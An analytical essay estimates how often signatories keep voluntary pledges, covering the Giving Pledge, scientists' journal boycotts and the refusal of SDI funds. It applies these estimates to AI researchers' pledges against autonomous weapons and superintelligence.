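Collins and colleagues work at the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Washington. In July 2025 they estimated how much signatories had given, using foundations' tax returns, press reports and lists of large donors. They then calculated

fulfillment ratio = gifts ÷ (gifts + remaining wealth).

Laura and John Arnold, for example, had given away about $4.76 billion, mostly to their own foundation, and had $2.93 billion left:

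4.76 ÷ (4.76 + 2.93) = 62%.

A ratio of 50% or more counts as fulfilling the pledge. Adding the gifts back to the remaining wealth approximates what the couple would have had if they had given nothing.

The approximation is poor for people who gave early, because the ratio uses the value of gifts when they were made but the value of wealth today. Suppose a man with $10 billion gave away half in 2010 and the other $5 billion has since grown to $19 billion. His ratio is 5 ÷ (5 + 19), or 21%. If he had kept everything until today and then given away half, it would be 50%. Whether the early giver has kept his promise depends on which year's wealth he promised, and the terms don't specify the year.

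The formula has a different problem for signatories who have died. Collins and colleagues count bequests as gifts, but their stated formula also leaves that money in the person's final wealth, so the denominator includes it twice. A woman who gave nothing while alive and left half of her $10 billion to charity would score 5 ÷ (5 + 10), or 33%, and seem to have fallen well short of her pledge. If she had left all of it to charity, she would score 50%, just enough to pass.

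Collins and colleagues don't seem to have applied this formula consistently. The banker David Rockefeller was worth $3.3 billion when he died and gave away $1.7 billion in total, including about $700 million from his estate. They put his share at roughly a third, which matches their formula. Counting the bequest once gives about 40%, still short of half. But they put the hotel heir Barron Hilton's share at 77%, while their formula gives just over 40% and counting his bequest once gives just over 60%.

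### One couple and eight estates

In 2010, 57 American individuals, couples and families signed the pledge. Of these, 32 were still billionaires in 2025, and they had given away an average of 17.8% of their wealth by the institute's measure. Only the Arnolds had reached 50%. The group's combined wealth had grown by 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation.

Collins and colleagues also examined the 22 American signatories who had died, whatever year they signed. Eight had given away at least half their wealth, including Chuck Feeney, a founder of Duty Free Shoppers, who gave away his entire $8 billion fortune while he was alive.

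In *America's billionaires are worth $5.7 trillion*, Burleigh (2025) reports these results as nine of 256 signatories following through. That makes adherence look far worse than the evidence shows, because it counts everyone else as having failed, although most are alive and still have time to fulfill the pledge. It also leaves out seven of the 2010 signatories who are no longer billionaires, largely because they gave so much away. One of them, David Green, gave away his ownership of the retail chain Hobby Lobby.

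The best estimate of adherence comes from the 22 signatories who have died, since only they have reached the deadline. Eight of them, or 36%, were counted as having kept the pledge. With so few people, the confidence interval runs from about 20% to 57%, even if we treat them as a random sample of signatories. The double counting may also have made the count of eight too low.

The institute's figures for signers who have died are also inconsistent. It counts 22 of them, but lists eight who fulfilled the pledge and 13 who didn't, which makes 21. It puts the combined wealth of all 22 at $43.4 billion, but that of the 14 of them who signed in 2010 at $59 billion. Leaving Allen's unsettled $20 billion estate out of the larger group's figures would explain both discrepancies, but this is a guess.

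The 283% growth in wealth is weaker evidence of broken promises than it sounds, because someone can become much richer and still leave most of their fortune to charity. About a quarter of the gain went to one couple, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, whose fortune rose from $4 billion to $173 billion. Collins told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the growth is "not the fault of the billionaires" but a result of how the economy is organized.

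Still, hardship can't explain why more than half of the signatories who have died apparently fell short, though it might explain why low earners miss the 10% pledge. Buffett (2010) wrote in *My Philanthropic Pledge* that he and his family would "give up nothing we need or want" by giving away 99% of his wealth.

### What critics and defenders say

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) describes the Institute for Policy Studies as progressive. The institute campaigns for higher taxes on wealth and calls the pledge "unfulfilled, unfulfillable, and not our ticket to a fairer, better future". A finding that billionaires' voluntary giving falls short helps its case, which is a reason to check its arithmetic but not to dismiss its data. Collins, who gave away his own inheritance, doesn't want the pledge to shut down and thinks it has helped get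 rich donors to discuss their giving publicly.

The Giving Pledge's organizers told Fortune that the report relies on incomplete data and leaves out gifts to foundations and other intermediaries (Lutz 2025, *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge*). The data are incomplete, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge. They can't see anonymous gifts, most gifts to donor-advised funds or much of what billionaires give through private companies. For the same reason, we should be careful with Burleigh's report that about a quarter of signatories had known donations of less than $1 million over ten years.

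But the institute did count gifts to foundations, which make up about $164 billion of the $206 billion it credits to the 2010 signatories. It complains that money can sit in a family's foundation for years before reaching a working charity. The pledge's terms allow this.

Defenders also say the pledge has changed what people expect of the very rich. Buffett called it "quite a success" in 2026, and its organizers say it is creating a new social norm. If they are right, the pledge could have led even billionaires who never signed to give more. However, the share of American billionaires who have signed hasn't grown, at about 14% in 2010 and 13% in 2025.

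### Signatories and other billionaires

None of these figures measures the pledge effect, and nobody appears to have published a matched comparison of what signatories and other billionaires give.

In raw comparisons, signatories look more generous than the richest Americans overall. Inside Philanthropy's *Vague Pledges Notwithstanding, Top Billionaires Remain a Stingy Lot* (2023) reported that the 400 richest Americans had given away less than 6% of their combined wealth by 2023. The institute's figure for the surviving billionaires who signed in 2010 was 17.8%. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) found that 13 of the 179 living American signatories (7%) were among the country's 50 biggest donors of 2024, as were 19 of the 400 richest Americans (5%). The groups overlap, and the 6% and 17.8% come from different researchers in different years.

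Selection could easily produce gaps like these. The media owner Ted Turner announced a $1 billion gift, a third of his wealth, more than a decade before he signed. Buffett had committed his shares to charity in 2006 and used his 2010 letter to "reiterate my intentions". Signing probably had little or no effect on how much either man gave.

*Why Give Away your Wealth?* (Sadeh, Tonin and Vlassopoulos, 2014) comes closest to comparing signatories with other billionaires, and it examines who signs. It matched signatories' names against a list of 472 American billionaires and found 76 of them. About 21% of those who had made their own fortunes had signed, compared with 2% of those who had inherited them. The richest were also somewhat more likely to sign. But wealth, its source, age and sex together explained only about 8% of the variation in who signed. A study that matched billionaires on those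 four traits alone would therefore miss most of what distinguishes signatories. It would also need to match them, at a minimum, on what they gave before 2010.

Such a study would also need to include signatories who have given away so much that they are no longer billionaires. Sadeh and colleagues' list left out some of them, and a study of giving that did the same would miss some of the pledge's most generous signatories.

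Critics of the pledge can point to the investor George Soros, who has given generously without signing it. Fortune (2026) reports that he has committed more than $32 billion to philanthropy since 1984 and that Forbes estimates he has given away 76% of his wealth, compared with 30% for Buffett. But Soros is unusual, since in 2023 Forbes estimated that 268 of the 400 richest Americans had given away less than 5% of their wealth. Comparing signatories with him is therefore a poor test of whether the pledge increases giving.

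### Buffett's two promises

In 2006 Buffett made what he called an "irrevocable" pledge to donate to the Gates Foundation every year for as long as Bill Gates or Melinda French Gates was alive and active in it, subject to some other conditions. In his 2010 Giving Pledge letter, he promised more than 99% of his wealth to philanthropy without naming a recipient.

Under the first promise, Buffett gave the Gates Foundation $48 billion over nearly two decades. In July 2026, he gave away 12 million Berkshire Hathaway shares worth just under $6 billion, none of which went to the foundation. In *Warren Buffett ends $48 billion in Gates Foundation donations*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes the break to his deteriorating relationship with Gates, particularly over Gates's alleged ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Whether Buffett broke his word depends on the other conditions in the 2006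 pledge.

Buffett's general promise still holds because giving to almost any charity fulfills it. All of the 2026 shares went to four foundations that his family runs or is associated with, and he says they will receive his remaining shares, worth about $140 billion, by the end of 2034. In Vanberg's experiment, people were more likely to keep a promise to the person they had made it to. But Buffett's case shows that a promise to a named recipient can end if the giver falls out with that recipient.

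A specific promise is easier to check, though. Buffett had named the Gates Foundation as the recipient and donated every year, so anyone could see within a day that it had received nothing in 2026. If he had lost interest in giving away the rest of his fortune, the Giving Pledge's terms wouldn't have required him to tell anyone. His 2034 deadline makes his own pledge easier to check than the one he asked other billionaires to sign.

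## Career costs: scientists' pledges to withhold their work

A scientist who promises to avoid a leading journal or refuse a certain kind of grant may be giving up a promotion, whereas Buffett said his pledge would not deprive him of anything he needed or wanted. Thousands of scientists have signed such pledges since the 1980s, and these are the closest precedents for AI researchers' pledges not to help build autonomous weapons or superintelligence. The most useful count of how many signatories kept their word comes from a boycott of the academic publisher Elsevier.

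### The Elsevier boycott after four years

In 2012 the mathematician Timothy Gowers criticized Elsevier in a blog post, and a website called The Cost of Knowledge soon began collecting signatures. Its organizers objected to Elsevier's high prices and its practice of selling libraries large bundles of journals they didn't want. Researchers could promise not to publish in Elsevier's journals, not to referee for them, or not to do editorial work for them. Nearly 16,000 people had signed by 2016, and over 80% of them had promised not to publish.

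Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016), in *On the Cost of Knowledge*, checked whether signatories kept that promise. They studied chemistry and psychology, which each had about 500 signatories, and used Google Scholar, ResearchGate, LinkedIn, personal websites and similar sources to find what each person had published since signing. Most recent Elsevier articles include the date the journal received the manuscript, so they could usually tell whether a signatory had submitted it before or after signing. If the date was missing, they didn't count the article as a broken promise.

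| What signatories had done since signing | Share |
|---|---|
| Published, but never with Elsevier | 37% |
| Published with Elsevier at least once | 23% |
| Published nothing that the researchers could find | 19% |
| Unknown, because the researchers couldn't identify them | 21% |

Among signatories known to have published something, 38% (23 ÷ (23 + 37)) had broken their promise within about four years. Leaving out people who published nothing makes sense, since they never had to choose a journal. Leaving out the people the researchers couldn't identify is more of a problem. The share of the whole sample that broke the promise could be anywhere from 23%, if none of them published with Elsevier, to 44%, if all of them did.

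Heyman and colleagues think 38% is too pessimistic. Some signatories may not have realized that *Cell* and *Neuron* belong to Elsevier, which took over their original publisher. Others published in free-to-read Elsevier journals, which they arguably hadn't promised to avoid. But the figure leaves out papers that Elsevier's journals rejected or were still considering, and four years is a short time to test a promise with no end date. The study didn't cover refereeing, which is usually anonymous.

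### Chemists, psychologists and their co-authors

Of the chemists in the sample, 29% had published with Elsevier since signing, compared with 17% of the psychologists. With about 500 people in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Co-authors are a better one. In both fields the first author has usually led the work and the last author usually supervises it, and one of them often decides where to send the paper. Heyman and colleagues found that signatories were neither first nor last author in 65% of cases in chemistry and 46% in psychology. That leaves 35% of cases in chemistry and 54% in psychology in which the signatory probably had a say. Multiplying these shares by the rates of breaking the promise gives

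chemistry: 29% × 35% ≈ 10%

psychology: 17% × 54% ≈ 9%.

The two fields look nearly the same once we count only people who probably influenced the choice of journal. The share of publishing signatories who broke the promise then falls from 38% to about 16%. This figure is rough, because some people may have published several papers with Elsevier and held a different author position on each.

It is also generous to signatories, since a middle author can always take her name off a paper. Heyman and colleagues suggest that few do, because they want credit for their work or feel pressure from their colleagues. A few signatories noted when they signed that they might not always get to choose the journal. Someone who pledges a tenth of her income can usually keep the promise on her own, but a chemist who promises to avoid a publisher also needs the cooperation of co-authors who may not have signed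 the pledge.

### What they would have published anyway

The study didn't measure how often similar scientists who hadn't signed published with Elsevier, so the 38% could reflect a large pledge effect or none.

Suppose Elsevier publishes one paper in five in a field, and researchers choose journals without caring who owns them. Someone who writes n papers then has a 1 − 0.8ⁿ chance of publishing at least one with Elsevier.

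| Papers written in four years | Chance of at least one with Elsevier |
|---|---|
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

Heyman and colleagues don't report how many papers the signatories wrote. If they typically wrote two, 38% is about what we would expect without a pledge. If they wrote five, the pledge might have prevented almost half of the expected breaches. Researchers also tend to return to the same few journals, so this calculation underestimates how many would avoid Elsevier by accident.

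Selection matters too, since some signatories may have stopped submitting papers to Elsevier before they signed. A better study would match signatories with non-signatories in the same field who had published as often before 2012, both overall and with Elsevier. Someone could still do this study because the necessary records are public.

### A pledge that cost almost nothing

Tal Yarkoni, a neuroimaging researcher, signed the Elsevier pledge in 2012 as a postdoc and described the next four years on his blog. In that time he sent Elsevier none of his own papers and declined all but two of its review requests. He had expected the pledge to noticeably affect his career, but the only effects he described were having to think a little longer, two or three times, about where to send a paper, and having a few dozen polite conversations about publishing.

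He could do this because he had good alternatives. A paper suitable for Elsevier's *NeuroImage* could go to *Cerebral Cortex* or *The Journal of Neuroscience* instead. He was already turning down about twice as many review requests as he accepted, so refusing Elsevier's just left him more time to review for other publishers.

When he signed, he also wrote that he would still submit to Elsevier if a trainee's career depended on it or if someone else was in charge of the project. The first situation never arose, but twice he argued against submitting to an Elsevier journal, lost the argument and stayed on the paper. He made his two exceptions for reviewing because the papers built heavily on his own work and he doubted the editors could find another suitable referee.

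Yarkoni would count as having broken his promise under Heyman and colleagues' method, even though he kept to the terms he had set for publishing. Their 38% must therefore include both people who made a few exceptions and people who ignored the pledge altogether.

People who lose little by keeping a pledge are more likely to keep it and write about it, so Yarkoni's experience isn't typical evidence of how the pledge affects careers. One commenter on his post, who taught at a little-known German university, had decided not to sign. He argued that Yarkoni and his students could rely on the reputation of a leading American university. His own students were very well trained, he wrote, but employers looked at the names of journals and universities instead of reading the papers.

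A more recent boycott also suggests that junior researchers' careers suffer more. In 2024 more than 550 scholars signed a letter of resignation from the journal *Gender, Work & Organization* after its publisher, Wiley, appointed editors they considered unsuitable. The organizers urged others to join them and withdraw papers they had already submitted. Times Higher Education's *‘Hypocritical’ journal walkout ‘left junior researchers in lurch’* (2025) reports on an interview study by Mustafa Ozbilgin and Milena Tekeste, who argue that many senior signatories went on to editorial roles at similar journals while junior ones gained nothing comparable. Ozbilgin said that many of the early-career researchers still had no job nine months later.

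Interviews can't show that anyone missed out on a job because they withdrew a paper, since many young academics fail to find jobs anyway. But giving up a paper in a top journal plausibly does more harm to the career of someone with two publications than to that of a professor with a hundred.

### Who would notice a breach

Yarkoni's colleagues were usually surprised to learn that he avoided Elsevier, because they couldn't tell from his list of publications. He recommends that students who want to avoid an argument with their supervisor suggest a different journal without saying why. But when researchers keep the pledge this quietly, colleagues probably won't notice if one of them breaks it. Her Elsevier paper would be public, but a colleague would have to remember that she had signed and know that Elsevier owns the journal.

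In the dispute over *Gender, Work & Organization*, people paid closer attention to who published in the journal. One scholar told Ozbilgin and Tekeste that people had to choose between cutting ties with the journal and being "ostracised and marginalised" by a powerful group. Anyone who published there was easy to spot, because there was only one journal to avoid and colleagues all knew about the walkout. This pressure probably makes signatories more likely to keep their pledges, but it also falls on people who never signed.

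### An open letter without enough journals

About 34,000 scientists signed an open letter begun in 2000 by a group called the Public Library of Science (PLOS), and they had far fewer alternatives than Yarkoni. In their pledge, quoted in Techdirt's *New Boycott In Support Of Open Access*, they said that from September 2001 they would publish in, edit or review for, and personally subscribe to only journals that made their research papers free through public online archives within six months of publication.

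A biologist could keep this promise only if enough journals changed their policies, and most didn't. On August 31, 2001, the day before the boycott was due to begin, PLOS (2001) wrote to tell signatories that it would launch its own journals. Knight (2001) reports that the organizers admitted that too few journals had complied for the boycott to take full effect. The organizers suggested that supporters publish, if necessary, in the journals that came closest to meeting the conditions.

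There doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for how many of the 34,000 kept the pledge. Techdirt writes that many failed to follow through, and PLOS's *Early History* says publishing stayed "largely unchanged" until PLOS became a publisher itself in 2003. The blogger Stephen Downes repeats another article's judgment that the boycott changed little behavior.

A count would be hard to interpret anyway. Sorting signatories' papers into open-access and subscription journals wouldn't show who kept the pledge, because a subscription journal that released its papers within six months met the terms. And a signatory who published in a closed journal after the organizers' advice in 2001 may have thought she was following that advice. Keeping the pledge was nearly impossible for many scientists at the time, so low adherence would be weak evidence of how seriously they took it.

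### One journal that didn't exist yet

Machine-learning researchers made a much easier promise in 2018. They pledged not to submit to, review for or edit *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal that Springer Nature had announced. *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018) quotes a report in *Science* that about 3,000 people had signed by mid-May. One supporter, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, said the purpose was "to lower the barriers to research progress" for scientists with few resources.

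The journal wasn't due to appear until 2019, so nobody's career depended on it yet. Machine-learning researchers could already publish in respected conferences and journals that were free for authors and readers. Employers don't seem to have been an obstacle either. The Register's *AI boffins rebel against closed-access academic journal* (2018) reports that 23 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had signed, and that the company let its researchers decide where to publish.

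Nobody appears to have published a count of how many signatories later wrote for the journal, though it would be easy to make one, since the organizers published the signatures and the journal names its authors. If the journal became prestigious, we should expect more signatories to write for it than did in its first year, because the low-ball experiments suggest that an early agreement has little effect once keeping it requires a much greater sacrifice.

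### Refusing money for missile defense

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, as a shield against nuclear missiles. Two years later, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". Thomsen (2018), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, gives the full text. The pledge was also partly a petition, because its signatories hoped to persuade the public and Congress to oppose the program.

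Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by May 1986. That October, The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'* reported nearly 7,000 signers, including nearly 60% of the faculty in 20 top physics departments.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the signers turned down SDI money or later took it. *Discursive Choices*, a scholarly study of the boycott, examines how scientists combined scientific and political arguments. A full count would need records of who applied for grants as well as who received them, because the pledge covered both. Faculty at Tufts University tried to make this information public by having a campus journal list which research proposals involved SDI funding. The list had appeared in one issue by early 1988,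 according to *Science and the Military*, a special issue of the magazine Science for the People, which opposed the program.

The magazine also reports that SDI funding for universities, adjusted for inflation, rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, then fell to $101 million in 1987. Universities thus took far more of this money after the pledge began than before. Signatories may still have kept their word, because other researchers could take the grants they refused. James Ionson, who ran the program's research office, said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". If he was right, every signatory could have kept the pledge without slowing the research much.

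Many signatories may have had no SDI money to refuse. *Interface with the Public*, part of the American Physical Society's ethics material, raises the question of whether it is misleading for a new graduate student to sign if her adviser's grant already pays for her research and she had no plans to apply for funding. Graduate students made up 43% of the signatories in May 1986. An SDI official told Physics Today that very little of the program's research was basic, and that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering communities had signed. He had an interest in playing down the boycott, but if he was right, the pledge attracted many people whose help the program didn't need.

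Other scientists gave up jobs or lines of research. Science for the People profiled some who had refused military work, though it's unclear from the profiles whether all of them had signed the pledge. Harrison Barrett, a physicist in Arizona, stopped working on optical computing after 20 years because the military had become so interested in it, and concentrated on medical imaging instead. Richard Ruquist left a well-paid job at a defense contractor. Andy Ruina, a Cornell professor who took no money from the Department of Defense, said that even his "little challenge" could have severe consequences for his career. The magazine chose these people because they refused, so their stories don't show how many others gave in.

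Signing could be risky even before anyone offered a grant. In 1985 the director of an Army laboratory at the University of Illinois ordered his staff to stop working with scientists who had distanced themselves from Star Wars. He withdrew the order after heavy criticism. The following year, the Pentagon official in charge of research contracts said that scientists were free to speak out and he was free not to fund them. Such threats probably discouraged some people from signing. If so, those who did sign were likely to be more committed or less dependent on military money, and either would have made them more likely to refuse Star Wars funding even without a pledge.

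Scientists in government and industrial laboratories had the most to lose. They typically had little control over where their funding came from, and Physics Today noted that for some, taking the pledge might amount to promising to resign. Organizers at these laboratories therefore wrote a different letter urging Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. More than 2,100 scientists and engineers from over 130 laboratories signed it. The letter didn't ask them to refuse any work, so those who worked on missile defense could sign it and keep their jobs.

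## What the evidence predicts for AI researchers' pledges

Like the laboratory scientists' letter to Congress about missile defense, most of the statements AI researchers have signed ask governments to act and don't commit the signatories to change their own behavior. The evidence about pledges therefore applies to only a few of these statements.

### Whose conduct each text is about

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) calls on governments to pass laws against weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Because those laws don't exist yet, its signatories also promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. The promise has no end date, and the text doesn't provide for monitoring. Some signatories had already asked the United Nations to consider new rules, but DSIAC's *Elon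 Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) notes that they hadn't previously promised as individuals not to develop these weapons. By 2026 the pledge had 5,218 signatures.

The same institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, a single sentence that calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) describes it as a call for the leading AI companies to stop. Because the statement is a petition, a signatory who works for one of those companies can keep working there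 without breaking a promise.

"Pacing the Frontier", which employees of the leading AI companies published in July 2026, is also a petition. It had 1,324 signatories by early August, according to Willison. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research (text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They don't ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

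Labels don't help much in classifying these texts. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* has a link labeled "Skip to the pledge", but the linked statement only calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) says no organization should start fully automated self-improvement of AI without the means to monitor and halt it. That could bind a signatory who runs an AI company, but it doesn't specify what an engineer should refuse to do.

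AI researchers don't seem to have signed any new pledge about their own work in 2025 or 2026. The nearest thing is a proposal from May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, under which researchers would promise to stop work if enough of their peers promised the same. No one has signed it yet.

### Why a petition leaves almost nothing to keep

The petition "Pacing the Frontier" doesn't commit its signers to anything, so no one can measure whether they kept to it. A signer could spend the next four years making AI research faster and still be consistent with the text, which says that companies can't easily slow down alone. At most, she would look inconsistent if she lobbied against the tools she had asked for. Her employer probably wouldn't object to her signature, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows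 for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the petition's language.

People can still feel let down when someone signs a petition and then does nothing. In September 2025, the AI scientists Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed a call for international agreements to prohibit uses of AI such as autonomous weapons. The following February, the Pentagon pressed the AI company Anthropic to drop its contractual limits on such uses. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) complains that an AI safety association led by Russell never issued a statement on the dispute. But the signatories' silence didn't break with the call, which had asked for international agreements.

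Signing a petition might still make people more willing to sign a pledge later. In Freedman and Fraser's study, signing a petition to keep California beautiful made participants more willing to accept a large sign in their yard. Nobody has tested whether signing a petition makes people more willing to give up a job.

### The 2018 pledge under pressure

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified projects for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had signed the 2018 pledge as an organization. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, its cofounder Shane Legg and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had signed as individuals.

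Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, campaigned against the deal and resigned over it. He writes that all these senior signatories stayed and that he knows of only one other person who left because of the deal.

This doesn't show that the signatories broke the pledge, because the pledge doesn't define "support". The contract says the AI shouldn't be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner says this wording isn't binding, and Google can't veto lawful uses. A signatory could argue that supplying a general-purpose model isn't supporting a weapon the buyer might put it in. Turner replies that a supplier who chooses not to know how the buyer uses the model is still responsible for that use. He was a party to the dispute, and he acknowledges that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations. He also discusses only a few famous signatories,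 who may not be typical of the other 5,000.

Google made a different decision about a more obviously military project. It entered a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones but withdrew in February 2026. The official reason was a lack of resources, but The Next Web cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. A project may be easier to refuse when its purpose is clear. But these are only two decisions by one company, and nothing shows that the pledge influenced either.

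Elon Musk also signed the pledge, and two of his companies, SpaceX and xAI, entered the same contest, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). The Decoder reports that the contest's later phases include finding targets and eventually engaging them. Whether taking part breaks the pledge depends on how much control a human has over each attack, which the contest's description doesn't make clear.

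Signatories may also change their minds. Hassabis has said that the world has become more dangerous and that AI companies need to work with governments. Turner also quotes him as saying that a company shouldn't fix its safety principles years ahead because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". People who sign a lifelong pledge also fix their principles years ahead.

### How AI researchers differ from the people studied

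None of the studies followed people who had promised to refuse AI work. The table compares AI researchers with the groups in those studies.

| Feature | People in the studies | AI researchers | Likely effect on durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of keeping the promise | Often small for Elsevier signatories; a tenth of income for givers | Nothing for many academics; a job, equity or a visa for some company staff | Weakens it for company staff |
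| Frequency of temptation | Each new paper, paycheck or meal | An occasional job offer for outsiders; every working day for people already in the field | Strengthens it for outsiders, weakens it for insiders |
| Visibility of a breach | Papers are public; donations and sexual behavior mostly aren't | Employers are often public; projects are often secret or classified | Weakens it, unless the promise is about where people work |
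| Clarity of terms | Clear for Elsevier and the 10% pledge; loose for billionaires | "Support" and "superintelligence" are open to argument | Weakens it, unless the text names specific work |
| Group support | Classmates, churches, other donors | Many worried colleagues, but also teams and managers who want the work done | Could go either way |
| Length of follow-up | Minutes to about ten years | No count yet for a promise that may last a whole career | Unknown; short studies miss later breaches |

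The most important difference is probably how much a signatory could lose by keeping the pledge. The researcher Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 after four months, warning that AI could kill everyone. Employees there have to stay six months before their stock vests, or becomes theirs to keep, so he left without any, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably left with their stock. A signatory might put off keeping a promise until the next vesting date, and a survey taken before then would count her as having broken it. Foreign researchers may worry more about their visas than about money. The May 2026 proposal points out that someone in the United States on an H-1B work visa has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job.

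Group support is harder to judge. By one count in Mowshowitz's article, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the evening it came out, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Many people signed, but most of their colleagues hadn't signed even a statement that required no sacrifice. Turner chose not to rely on a large group threatening to quit together because he thought Google could break it up by offering a few senior members large bonuses to stay.

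On the other hand, AI researchers who sign a public list by name can't easily disown their pledge later, whereas most of Rosenbaum's virginity pledgers did. But *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the petition's signatory list, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous.

### A first estimate, and what is wrong with it

Suppose 1,000 AI researchers promise to refuse a certain kind of work. The closest available figure for adherence comes from the Elsevier boycott, in which 62% of signatories known to have published something had avoided the publisher for about four years. For the share who comply because of the pledge, we can borrow Giving What We Can's estimate that 33% of its signatories' donations wouldn't have happened without the organization. This gives

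complying after four years: 1,000 × 62% = 620

complying because of the pledge: 620 × 33% ≈ 205.

The other 415 would have refused the work anyway, and 380 would have broken their promise. Both steps of this calculation have serious problems.

The 62% covers only people who published and so had to choose a journal. Many AI researchers will never get an offer to work on weapons. If only 200 of the 1,000 got one and 62% of them refused, 124 people would have turned down the work, and another 800 would have kept the pledge without ever getting an offer. Adherence would then be 92%, but the pledge could have changed the behavior of at most 124 people, and the one-third share would put the number at about 41. High adherence to a pledge like the one on autonomous weapons would therefore be weak evidence that it works.

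62% is probably too high an estimate for signatories who already do the work they promise to give up. A psychologist can send a paper to another journal and keep her salary, but an engineer who refuses to train larger models may have to find another job, and her employer will probably try to persuade her to stay.

Four years is also short for a lifelong promise. If signatories kept breaking the promise at the same yearly rate, the share keeping it would fall from 62% after four years to 30% after ten and 9% after twenty. Giving What We Can's records suggest that dropout slows after the first two years, which would make the later figures higher. However, unlike a lapsed donor who can start giving again, someone who has helped build a weapon can't undo it.

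The one-third figure is even less reliable. It is a share of money, so it doesn't show that one donor in three gives because of the pledge. It is also based on donors' own guesses, and it includes the effects of the organization's other work as well as those of signing the pledge.

The estimate of 205 people in 1,000 implies a pledge effect of about 20 percentage points, which is larger than the effects found in studies that measured people's behavior. The trial of voting pledges found 3.7 points, and the honesty oaths that worked raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 points. For virginity pledges, the RAND study estimated about 9 points, while Rosenbaum's better-matched comparison found no clear effect. None of these promises resembles giving up a job, but the results suggest that 205 is too high. An effect of 0 to 10 points, or up to 100 people in 1,000, is more plausible.

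### Three kinds of promise

The ranges below, each for 1,000 signatories, are judgments based on this evidence, not confidence intervals. The first two rows are for four years after signing, and the last is for the period when the signatories are supposed to stop work.

| Promise | Number who comply | Number who comply because they signed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lifelong refusal of named work | 500 to 900 | 0 to 100 | Moderate at four years, low after ten |
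| Vague promise, such as to develop AI responsibly | No agreed count; nearly all would say they comply | 0 to 20 | Moderate |
| Promise to stop if enough others do, once the condition is met | 100 to 500 | Most of those who stop | Low |

When a pledge is a clear refusal to do certain work, adherence depends mainly on who signs. Adherence should be near the top of the range if most signatories are academics or work in other fields, but it could be at or below the bottom if they would have to leave their current jobs to keep the pledge. Naming the work precisely should help, because colleagues can then tell when someone has broken the pledge. It would help more if signatories confirmed publicly every year that they were still keeping it, since goals seem to work better when other people watch the results.

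A vague promise lets people decide that whatever they are doing is allowed. Dissonance theory predicts that they will do so, since reinterpreting a promise is easier than resigning. The argument over the word "support" shows how this can happen even with a text that looks fairly definite. But nobody has measured how vague pledges affect AI researchers, and some people may take even a vague promise seriously.

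Under the conditional promise proposed in May 2026, each researcher would agree to stop work on advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months if at least a set number of employees at every leading AI company also signed. They could do this by taking leave, refusing to work on anything but safety, or walking out against company policy. The organizers would publish the number of signatories at each company without naming the companies, and would keep signatories' names confidential unless the condition was met.

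The condition will most likely never be met. The proposal lists seven companies, including two in China. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching the required number, the chance that all seven would reach it is only about 21% (0.8⁷). The least willing company would decide the outcome, and Mowshowitz notes that xAI was conspicuously missing from "Pacing the Frontier". Until the condition is met, everyone complies automatically, so their adherence is not evidence that they would keep the pledge once it applied.

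If the pledge's condition were met, signatories would have to make the whole sacrifice at once. In the low-ball experiments, people who had agreed early were usually more likely to go ahead after the price rose, but not when it rose by half or more. Signatories who find that stopping could mean losing a job, not just a few months' pay, may face an increase at least that large. Signatories could also withdraw before the condition is met, since the proposal says people may need to revoke a pledge if their circumstances change. Organizers can also back down, as those of the PLOS letter did when too few journals met its terms.

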